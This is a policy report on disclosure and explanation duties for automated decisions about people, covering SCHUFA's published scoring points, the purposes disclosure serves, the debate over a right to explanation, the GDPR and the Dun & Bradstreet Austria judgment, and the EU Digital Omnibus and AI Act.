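# What transparency disclosure can achieve for understanding automated decisions

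## What can be disclosed about an automated decision

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that guide the employees who decide. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, the bank can tell her two different things. It can describe how the system works for all applicants, including which facts it considers, how much each one counts and how often it makes mistakes. Or it can explain why it rejected her application, perhaps because two late payments last year outweighed a steady income. A law that demands "transparency" may require either kind of disclosure, and anyone who drafts such a law or checks whether it works has to know which.

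An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially influences. This includes the many cases where a person signs off a result that a program has largely settled. The phrase "materially influences" also appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Under the statute, software materially influences a decision if its output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A tool that only summarises a file for a human reviewer is not covered. The statute also distinguishes the developer, which builds or sells a system, from the deployer, which uses it to decide about people. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, the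 applicant is the affected person, and the developer may be a company she has never heard of.

System-level disclosure describes how a system works for everyone, while decision-level explanation describes why one person got a particular result. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made much the same distinction between "system functionality" and "specific decisions", and added that what can be disclosed depends on timing. Before a decision, a credit-scoring company can describe only its system, since no reasons for a particular result exist yet. Afterwards, it can also give the applicant's score, the data it considered in her case and the weight each item carried. They allowed an exception for simple models. If a company fully discloses one, an applicant can in principle predict the reasons for her result before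 she applies. Much of the argument over disclosure is about how widely this exception applies.

### From bare notice to source code

A deployer that describes its system can stop at any of several points, which run roughly from least to most:

1. that a system takes part in the decision at all;
2. its purpose, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay;
3. the types of data it uses and their sources, such as the bank's own account records or a credit bureau's file;
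4. the criteria, meaning the particular facts it takes from those data, such as the number of late payments in the past year;
5. the weights and cut-offs: how much each criterion counts, and what total is enough;
6. the error rates: how often the system turns away people who would have repaid and accepts people who do not;
7. the code, and the data from which the developer built the system.

Error rates fit the order least well, because they describe a system's results rather than how it works. A bank could publish them without revealing its criteria. A system's error profile is the full set of these rates, for each kind of mistake and each group of people. The applicant could learn from it that the bank wrongly refuses, say, one good borrower in ten, but not whether it wrongly refused her.

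People often do not know whether a decision is automated at all. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* recounts a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, in which 62 percent of the Facebook users studied did not know that Facebook selected the posts in their feeds. In October 2025 Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), reviewed 23 government agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) reports that 17 percent disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they publish under freedom of information law. Outside sources suggested that another 9 percent probably automated decisions, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 74 percent did. An agency may have this authority without using it,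 so these figures do not measure concealment.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information such programs use and what kinds of decisions the programs make or substantially shape. This duty covers part of the third step and nothing above it. It does not require organisations to notify affected people individually, and it gives those people no right to ask for more information.

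The German credit bureau SCHUFA has climbed further. For its older scores, which it tailored to particular industries, SCHUFA names types of data, such as previous payment defaults and the use of credit. For its new score SCHUFA publishes twelve criteria and the points for each, which add up to a total on a scale from 100 to 999. The points are exact enough to bring out things that a bare list of criteria would hide. Under the criterion "age of the oldest credit card", SCHUFA gives 24 points to a person who has no card. Someone who takes out her first card gets nothing for six months, then 14 points, then 23 after a year, so for more than a year the card leaves her worse off than she was without it. (After fifteen years it earns 81.)

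Publishing the points discloses only half of the fifth step. SCHUFA notes that each company decides for itself whether to go through with a transaction. Banks also consider data other than the score. An applicant can therefore work out her score and still have to guess whether it was high enough for her lender. Her lender may also not have switched to the new score. SCHUFA said about 25 percent of its industry-score customers already used it, and expected about half to do so by the end of 2026.

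### Who receives what

The refused applicant needs a short account of her own case that includes the data the bank held on her, so that she can correct a mistake, and enough of the reasoning to decide whether to object. The public, which in practice often means journalists, researchers and campaign groups, asks whether the system should exist and whom it disadvantages. The system's criteria and its error rates by group are more useful for answering those questions than any one person's result. A regulator or a court checks whether the system complies with the law, and may be able to demand records that the deployer keeps from everyone else. An expert auditor needs the code and the data, or at least the chance to run the system on test cases.

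Colorado's statute requires different disclosures to different parties. A deployer must give notice beforehand that it uses an automated decision system. Within thirty days of a refusal, it must give the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it, and a way to request the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data. The developer must give the deployer more information, including known harmful uses, known limitations and the categories of data in the training set. A staff member who reviews a refusal must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. The list of what the refused person must receive does not include this information, although the attorney general must clarify that list in rules due by 1 January 2027, and lenders have separate duties under federal law. Neither the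 consumer nor the reviewer can demand proprietary source code or model weights.

Giving everyone the most detailed document would not solve the problem. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, use David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal when the audience cannot understand or use the information, and an organisation can hide an awkward fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. They argue that most technical work on explaining AI gives the public only nominal transparency, because lay readers cannot follow it and it does not relate to anything they could do about the result.

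Experts want more than a simple summary. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what radiologists wanted to know before trusting an automated cancer prognosis system. They asked how it performed against human experts, what data it was trained on, and whether it had access to information that they did not. Explaining the system's output for a single image would answer very little of this.

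Deployers also have reasons to withhold from applicants what they show to an auditor. A person who knows that a credit model uses her account balance can move money in for a few days. According to *Transparency and Accountability*, the risk of such gaming is greatest where a model relies on weak proxies for what matters, and secrecy gives such a model only limited protection because people can learn a good deal by trying different inputs. Published rules also affect people who don't want to cheat. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), includes complaints from people who felt they had to weigh a cheaper provider against the points they would lose by switching.

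### Three kinds of opacity

An applicant may not understand her refusal for several reasons, and a duty to disclose is based on only one of them, that someone is keeping information from her. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state agency hides its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most affected people cannot read code. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself. The program develops its own way of combining a great many inputs, which need not resemble human reasoning, so even a specialist with the full code may be unable to explain a decision in ordinary words.

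Disclosure can remove secrecy, which people do challenge. After a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer because of a credit score, the customer pursued the method behind the score as far as the EU's Court of Justice. But if a bank gives an applicant ten thousand lines of code and she lacks the technical skill to read them, she still has to depend on an expert's explanation or the bank's own summary.

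Disclosing a complex model doesn't make it simple, even for an expert. Running a fully disclosed model on thousands of test cases is a good way for an auditor to find faults, but the auditor may still be unable to explain briefly the result for a particular applicant. To deal with this complexity, the deployer has to choose an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to result. Failing that, the deployer can compute a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact for a model too complex to follow directly, but somebody then has to check that the account is true.

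### How a scorecard and a learned model reach a result

A scorecard is a model that adds fixed points for each fact about a person and compares the total with a cut-off. The points usually come from statistics on past borrowers, but once set they are the same for everybody. SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person with no record of payment defaults, whatever the rest of her file contains, and 100 to a person who has just settled one. Because each fact contributes separately, anyone who has the points, the cut-off and her own data can redo the sum and see where she lost points. The table of points may not show the whole procedure, though. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and reports the default to the company that asked.

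To build a more complex learned model, a developer gives a program the records of many past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and the program repeatedly adjusts the model's settings until its predictions closely match those outcomes. One common design consists of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the applicant's information and produces a number, and the model combines these numbers into a prediction. A fact can matter in many trees, and its effect in each depends on the results of the other tests. A recent change of address might count against an applicant who has just started a job but make no difference to one who has held hers for ten years. Even a printout of all the model's settings would therefore not show a fixed number of points for a change of address.

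This difference affects the fifth step of disclosure, the weights. In a scorecard the weights are system-level facts, because they are the same for everyone, and publishing them comes close to explaining each decision in advance. In a model of many trees, a fact may have a weight only in relation to a particular person's file. Wachter and colleagues listed the weighting of features under explanations of specific decisions. If a law requires deployers to disclose "the weights", a deployer using a scorecard can therefore publish a short table, but one using a model of many trees may have to calculate the weights separately for each applicant.

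### The two questions

Germany offers some early evidence on whether system-level disclosure can give a refused applicant what an explanation of her refusal would give, since SCHUFA published its scoring points. Between March and May 2026, the German consumer advice centres recorded cases of people whose rating had dropped with the change to the new score, although their finances had not changed, and who could not tell why. One man had more than 300,000 euros at his disposal, no debts and a score of 695. Some wrote to SCHUFA with specific questions and got general remarks about the procedure. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking and warns that they do not show how common such experiences are.

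Many of the complaints concern the fall from the old score to the new one. The published points cover only the new score, so people can add up their current score but have no comparable way to work out their old one. Fuller disclosure might have helped them. Other people knew which criterion had counted and objected to it. One person in Hesse asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" More detail about the points would not have answered that, because the question was why the length of time at an address should count at all.

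The other question is how long a duty to disclose should last. If explanation methods become good enough to show each applicant reliably why a system refused her, a legislator could treat the duty to publish criteria and weights as temporary and let it lapse. The applicant would lose nothing if an explanation gave her everything that disclosure had. But a regulator or journalist looking for a pattern across thousands of refusals would learn little from an explanation of one.

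## Decide what the affected person must be able to do

Whether disclosure can replace an explanation depends on what the refused applicant wants to do next. If a credit bureau has mixed up her file with a neighbour's, disclosing the bank's full scoring method will not show her the mistake. If she thinks no bank should consider how long she has lived at her address, an explanation of her own refusal will not settle whether banks should. People may want information about an automated decision for at least five purposes, and each requires different facts.

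### Five purposes

A person may want to decide whether to submit to the system before she applies. She needs to know that software takes part in the decision, what it is for, what kinds of data it uses, how often it makes mistakes, and whether she can go elsewhere or ask a human to decide. System-level disclosure can supply all of this, but people often have nowhere else to go. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application involved a personality test, so he would have had little choice even with a notice about the test.

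To correct wrong data, the applicant needs to know what the bank holds about her, where each item came from and whom to ask for a change. She can learn from a description of the system that late payments count and that the data on them comes from a credit bureau, but she needs her own record to find out that the bureau has wrongly listed one. That record contains no reasoning, so it isn't an explanation, and a designer who wants people to find errors has to require access to it separately. Published criteria still help, because they let her avoid spending weeks correcting an old address that the system ignores.

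Contesting a refusal means arguing that the bank misapplied its rule, or that the rule is wrong for someone in her position. For this she needs the rule, the facts about her that went into it, the result, and the bank's reason for thinking that the rule suits her case. (The EU's Court of Justice also treats explanation as a means of contesting decisions.)

Sometimes people can correct a decision knowing only the rule behind it. The Australian government used a program to detect welfare overpayments that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in half a year and claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The program would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, and the government might demand the benefits back. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigns had publicised the method,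 people could correct mistaken debts without learning how the program had handled their own files. Disclosure helped because one simple fault caused many of the errors, and the people affected knew when they had worked. Neither condition holds for an applicant refused by a model made of many decision trees.

Someone who accepts the refusal may want to change her situation and apply again. She needs to know which facts she can change, how large a change is enough, how long the change will take to count, and whether the rule is likely to stay the same. A scorecard with a published cut-off gives her most of this. From SCHUFA's points, for instance, she could see that taking out a first credit card may count against her. For a complex model, general disclosure may show her only roughly which changes would help, so she may need a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have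 altered her result.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a partial substitute, Credit Karma's online simulator, which shows a user how a new card or loan would change her credit score, given her current record. The same step might have a different effect for someone with another record, and if the model is complex, users may wrongly conclude that it follows a simple rule. Selbst and Barocas also object to making this purpose the main one. They argue that doing so takes the rule as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects.

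The remaining purpose, which the applicant shares with voters, journalists and regulators, is to judge whether the rule is justified. All of them need to know the rule and its purpose, its error profile, and why the deployer chose it over other rules. An explanation of one refusal is not enough for this. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, shows that an agency can explain why it refused a claim for public benefits without revealing the sources of its data, its suppliers' commercial interests or any systematic bias. System-level disclosure can do better, but only if it includes the deployer's reasons for choosing the rule, which none of the seven steps from bare notice to source code requires.

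| Purpose | Minimum facts | Can system-level disclosure supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to submit to the system | That software takes part; its purpose, types of data and error rates; the alternatives | Yes, though the facts are of use only to someone who has an alternative |
| Correcting wrong data | The person's own record, the source of each item, where to send a correction | No; it can only show which items are worth checking |
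| Contesting the decision | The rule, the facts used, the result, the reason the rule suits the case | In part; enough if the rule itself is at fault, or if the person can apply it to her own facts |
| Changing one's situation | Which changeable facts count, how much, how soon, and whether the rule will last | Largely, for a scorecard with its cut-off; only roughly for a complex model |
| Judging whether the rule is justified | The rule, its purpose, the error profile, the reasons and the rejected alternatives | Yes, if the duty covers reasons as well as criteria |

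### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that banks and agencies may not decide for themselves how much of this to provide, because people have a right to explanation. She understands a right as a limit on a decision-maker's discretion. The limit, she says, must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and its burdens must be tolerable for everyone concerned.

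The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods such as jobs. In such institutions, she argues, power is legitimate only if people can adapt to the rules and get mistakes corrected. Most people already accept this about punishment, since they agree that a state should not punish someone who had no chance to learn what the law required. Deciding whether to submit has little place in her argument because these institutions leave people no real choice, but the other four purposes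 fit.

Evidence of wrongdoing may be easier to provide than an explanation, but people may not understand the evidence without one. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and employers rejected him for every one of those jobs although he was qualified. When a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality test, his father had enough evidence to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh argues that most applicants would not have seen what the score meant. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer uses the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

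On this view, the "right to explanation" is less personal than the phrase suggests. Vredenburgh asks for the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, but does not generally require a history of the individual decision. For people who want to plan, she also asks for general facts about what causes the outcomes that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. She thinks that tailoring an explanation to every person would cost too much, while a short general one may be hard to use without help. She therefore proposes a high-level description of the rules together with free experts, much like the caseworkers who guide people through a welfare system. In the terms used here, this is mostly system-level disclosure, with reasons and human help added.

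The argument is strongest where a general description fits each case closely. A general description of a complex model may fit most cases and still be wrong about the applicant contesting her decision. Vredenburgh tolerates rougher descriptions where a system distributes benefits, but where it imposes harms or distributes entitlements and the stakes are high, she holds that the right excludes procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, so a bank could not rely on a rough description. She also accepts that loan applicants need more personal explanations in societies where poorer people depend on credit for things like education.

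Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), by contrast, argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including the explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. They contend that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A legislator does not have to settle this dispute, because a duty to disclose can be worth having even if nobody has a moral right to the information. But a statute can also be poorly targeted. If a law requires "an explanation" without naming a purpose, a deployer can comply without helping the applicant do anything she could not do before.

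### Clear rules that make no sense

The person in Hesse who asked what a flat had to do with finances was questioning the connection between the two, not complaining about secrecy. Selbst and Barocas distinguish this complaint from the more familiar one about black boxes. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice, as may happen with a model of many trees. A model is nonintuitive if it relies on a statistical relationship that people cannot make sense of, which can be true even of a three-line scorecard whose rules anyone can follow.

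One of their examples is a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could award applicants points for installing such a browser and publish the points in a single sentence. Every applicant could then work out her score, but she could still reasonably ask why her browser should affect her chance of a job. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser shows that someone makes active, informed choices. That may be true, but he devised this explanation to fit the result.

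People usually judge a disclosed rule by asking whether they can tell such a story, and sometimes this works well. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors could see that something was wrong, because patients with asthma did better in the data only after going to hospital earlier and being treated faster. Treating them as low-risk would have endangered them. But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known whether to trust it. People can also find an intuitive explanation for almost anything. Another model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, and people readily explain this by saying that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in snow. They concluded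 that the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Understanding every line of a model also doesn't tell people whether its use is justified. One lender may use a forecast of default to decide whom to refuse. Another may use the same forecast to find people in poorly served areas who will accept a high interest rate because they have few other offers. The second practice is predatory, but a description of the model would be the same in both cases. To judge a rule, people have to know what the deployer was trying to achieve, what it considered and rejected, and how it uses the result.

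Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices and make the record available to the public or to a court. They imagine a credit model that uses social media data and refuses Black applicants more often than others. If a court asked why such data should matter, an engineer could say only that the data predict default. The record might show that her team had tested the model without the data and found a larger racial gap. This would not prove that the model is acceptable, but it would give the court better evidence than whether social media "sounds" relevant to credit.

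A regulator does not need this level of detail from every deployer at once. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose starting with error rates and outcomes for different groups, which a deployer can publish without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system. If there were large disparities, the deployer would then have to explain itself or disclose more.

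### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that many proposals of this kind would hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can inspect the mental process behind it, and she may be mistaken about it herself. Zerilli and colleagues quote one researcher's view that human credit checkers rely heavily on their impression in the first few seconds, so a well-groomed applicant does better than a dishevelled one. An officer swayed in this way would be unlikely to record it in the file. The paper also cites a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

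Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they object to the kind of explanation that regulators want. If a woman stays at home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough, and a map of her brain activity would not improve it. By the same standard, a bank's software should report which factors counted and how much, as a judge might when passing sentence. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a House of Lords committee that was prepared in 2018 to delay some uses of neural networks, a particularly complex kind of learned model, until the networks could produce full explanations. In their view, such a delay could keep better systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

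One reply is that a loan officer sees a limited number of applicants, while a single model may decide about millions. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions, and that the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a model decides. Their answer is correct but incomplete, and it concedes much of what their opponents want. A bank's model does the work of the whole lending department, including whoever wrote its lending policy, so the fair comparison is with that policy. People expect institutions to be able to state and defend their policies.

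Another reply is that software repeats its errors uniformly. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she handles, while a fault in a model affects every applicant with the same facts, as the Australian debt notices showed. This uniformity also makes faults easier to find, because an auditor can change one fact in a file and run the model again, which nobody can do with a loan officer. This supports disclosing and testing the system more than giving individuals longer explanations.

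Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human minds are opaque in ways that are fairly stable and much alike from person to person, so people have long experience of how human judgment goes wrong. Opaque AI systems, Hill argues, change quickly, differ in their data, design and goals, and may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. Hill does not measure either kind of opacity. The argument justifies extra scrutiny of unfamiliar learned models, but hardly of a fixed scorecard, which is more predictable than any loan officer.

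Refused applicants may also have no one to question. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. State Senator Vi Simpson, whom Vredenburgh quotes, recalled that applicants could once call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. A caseworker's account of her own thinking may be unreliable, but she can look at the file, answer a follow-up question and correct the mistake. The remedy is a member of staff with access to the file and authority to act on it, because disclosing how the model worked would not have shown anyone which signature was missing.

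The objection therefore succeeds against demands that every applicant receive a technical account of how a model works. It is much weaker against duties to publish rules, reasons and error rates, or to let people see their own records. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, so a legislator could achieve equal treatment by imposing the same duties on human decisions instead of relaxing them for automated ones.

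### Record which purposes the duty serves

Before drafting a disclosure duty, its designer should write down which of the five purposes it serves, who will use the information and what minimum facts each purpose requires. Australia's new requirement for privacy policies helps people decide whether to submit but does little for the other four purposes. A duty to publish points and cut-offs would help people change their situation, but would not help them find mistakes in their files.

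A legislator can reasonably leave a purpose out. She may decide, for example, that detailed advice on how to qualify would encourage too much gaming, and rely on correction and contest instead. But she should record that choice, because evaluators need to know what the duty is for to tell whether it works. Counting the notices that deployers published would not show this. If the purpose is correction, evaluators can count the errors that people found and the deployer fixed. If it is contest, they can check whether people used the information to bring challenges, and whether any succeeded.

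## Find out what the law requires to be disclosed or explained

A new disclosure duty adds to duties that already exist, and these vary from place to place. If a bank in Vienna refuses a loan, the applicant can ask how its software used her data to reach the result. A bank in Denver that refuses the same application must give its main reasons, at least if the applicant asks, but federal credit law does not require it to explain how its software works. Laws differ in whether they require facts about the system or reasons for the individual decision, who must be informed, and which decisions are covered. Coverage is easy to overlook, but an applicant whose case falls outside a law gets nothing from it.

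### The GDPR before and after a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 13 covers data an organisation collects from the person herself, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, for example from a credit bureau. Both articles require the organisation to tell her, unprompted, if it makes automated decisions with serious effects on her. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her. Article 15 entitles her to request the same information at any time, along with a copy of her data.

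A bank normally gives its Article 13 notice when the applicant hands over her data, so the notice can only describe the system. She can make an Article 15 request after the refusal. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "the logic involved" means more in the response to that request than it does in the notice.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, does include a right "to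 obtain an explanation of the decision". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals alone do not create binding duties.

The word "solely" excludes many decisions from Article 22. The article does not apply if a loan officer really weighs each application and uses the software's score as one consideration, and the duty to explain the logic is certain only for decisions the article covers. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by calculating a score if the lender draws strongly on that score. In that case, the bureau has the duties even if a bank employee makes the final decision. The rule may still not cover a recruiter who reads every application after software has ranked them, although the ranking probably affects which ones she reads carefully.

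### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied the following year that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the legislators kept it only in the recital. They also argued that Article 15 should require only a description of the system, because it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14 and should have the same meaning.

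Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should enable them to use their rights. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, arguing that someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data went in can work out what came out and why.

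This argument is convincing for a scorecard, but not for a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Their other argument, about what the information is for, is stronger. If Wachter and colleagues were right, a bank could send every refused applicant the same standard letter, and applicants would have a right to contest the decision without the information they need to do so.

In joint guidelines of February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked organisations to find simple ways of telling people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria for it, but did not require them to disclose the full algorithm. An applicant could not tell from the guidelines whether a bank had to give her its general criteria or the reasons for her own refusal.

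### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a contract costing ten euros a month with a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at its forecast of her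 behaviour.

The ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert said the agency should disclose the personal data that had gone into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

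The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false. The score that the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy enough for a payment of ten euros a month. The court reasoned that if the law gave people no way to verify such an account, any organisation could send them incorrect information, and the right of access would be useless. It referred the case to the Court of Justice.

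The judges held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case. They relied on recital 71 and, like Selbst and Powles, on the purpose of the information, since people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from what it had told her, it therefore had to explain the difference.

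The judgment is also fairly specific about the form an explanation must take. An organisation does not comply merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The judges added that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and that complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining (paragraph 61). They suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). For instance, an agency might tell a customer that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

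The Court treated the explanation separately from access to the data. CK can use her right to a copy of her data to check whether the agency has her correct address, regardless of how the agency explains its logic.

The Court of Justice held that an organisation that claims a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had as a rule excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state may not fix the result of this weighing in advance. The agency can still keep its formula from CK, but an independent authority or court must examine it first.

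For a refused applicant this is a large improvement on a standard letter, but the judgment leaves much to national courts. A court could read paragraph 61 as requiring only a list of the data used, which would not show CK what weighed against her. A counterfactual would show her one way to get a better result but not whether the rule was reasonable, and it would be no more reliable than "equal weighting" if nobody checked it. CK did not get a right to inspect other people's scores and has to rely on an authority or court to do so. The Court sent its answers back to Vienna more than five years after the first ruling in her favour.

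The order went to the credit agency because the phone operator probably could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A law that placed this duty only on deployers would not cover such cases unless it also required their suppliers to help.

### What the pending GDPR amendments would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would, in part, amend the GDPR. The proposal would change the articles around Article 15, but not the wording of Article 15 that CK relied on.

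The Commission wanted to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It also wanted to state that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi feared that this would make automated decisions easier for companies to justify. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early text from the member states that dropped the change. Later texts brought part of it back. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reported that the May version kept the person's "right not to be subject" to such decisions and moved the point about contracts into a recital. He regretted that move because he considered the point the Commission's most useful clarification.

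The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, contains that recital. Under it, a bank could let software alone decide on loans even if its staff could do so, but it should choose the least intrusive of any equally effective automated methods. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Making the contract exception easier to use might even lead to more explanations, since Article 15 clearly requires them for solely automated decisions. But some applicants would rather have a loan officer decide than get an explanation of an automated decision.

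A change to Article 12 could harm refused applicants more. At present an organisation may reject requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would also let it reject an access request from someone who abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Most refused applicants have other purposes, because they want a loan or a job, and some are preparing a lawsuit. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand his records from a dentist to prepare a claim against her, so the purpose does not matter under current law. According to EDRi, the member states replaced the Commission's phrase with a test of whether the organisation can demonstrate an "abusive intention". The June recital gives the example of a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. That test should protect an applicant who only wants to know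 why a bank refused her, but EDRi still wants the law to say expressly that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive.

The package would also exempt some small businesses from giving the notice required by Article 13. One example is a craftsman whose clients already know who he is and why he has their address. The exemption would not apply to organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22.

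None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can start only then, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that any line could still change. A designer should therefore work from the present GDPR and the 2025 judgment, and watch Article 12 most closely.

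### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act imposes duties according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Two of the Act's articles are easy to confuse because both concern transparency.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that the deployer can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. This system-level disclosure is fairly demanding and includes part of the error profile, but a refused applicant has no right to see it. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell her that it uses such a system in decisions about her.

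Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that relies on the output of an Annex III system for a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly helps people whose cases involved a human decision-maker, such as the job applicant whose recruiter read a ranked list. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on what "main elements" means, and a deployer might try to meet the requirement by describing the outcome instead of the reasons for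 it.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in another part of the Digital Omnibus. The member states adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and it has been in force since July. Barczentewicz reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

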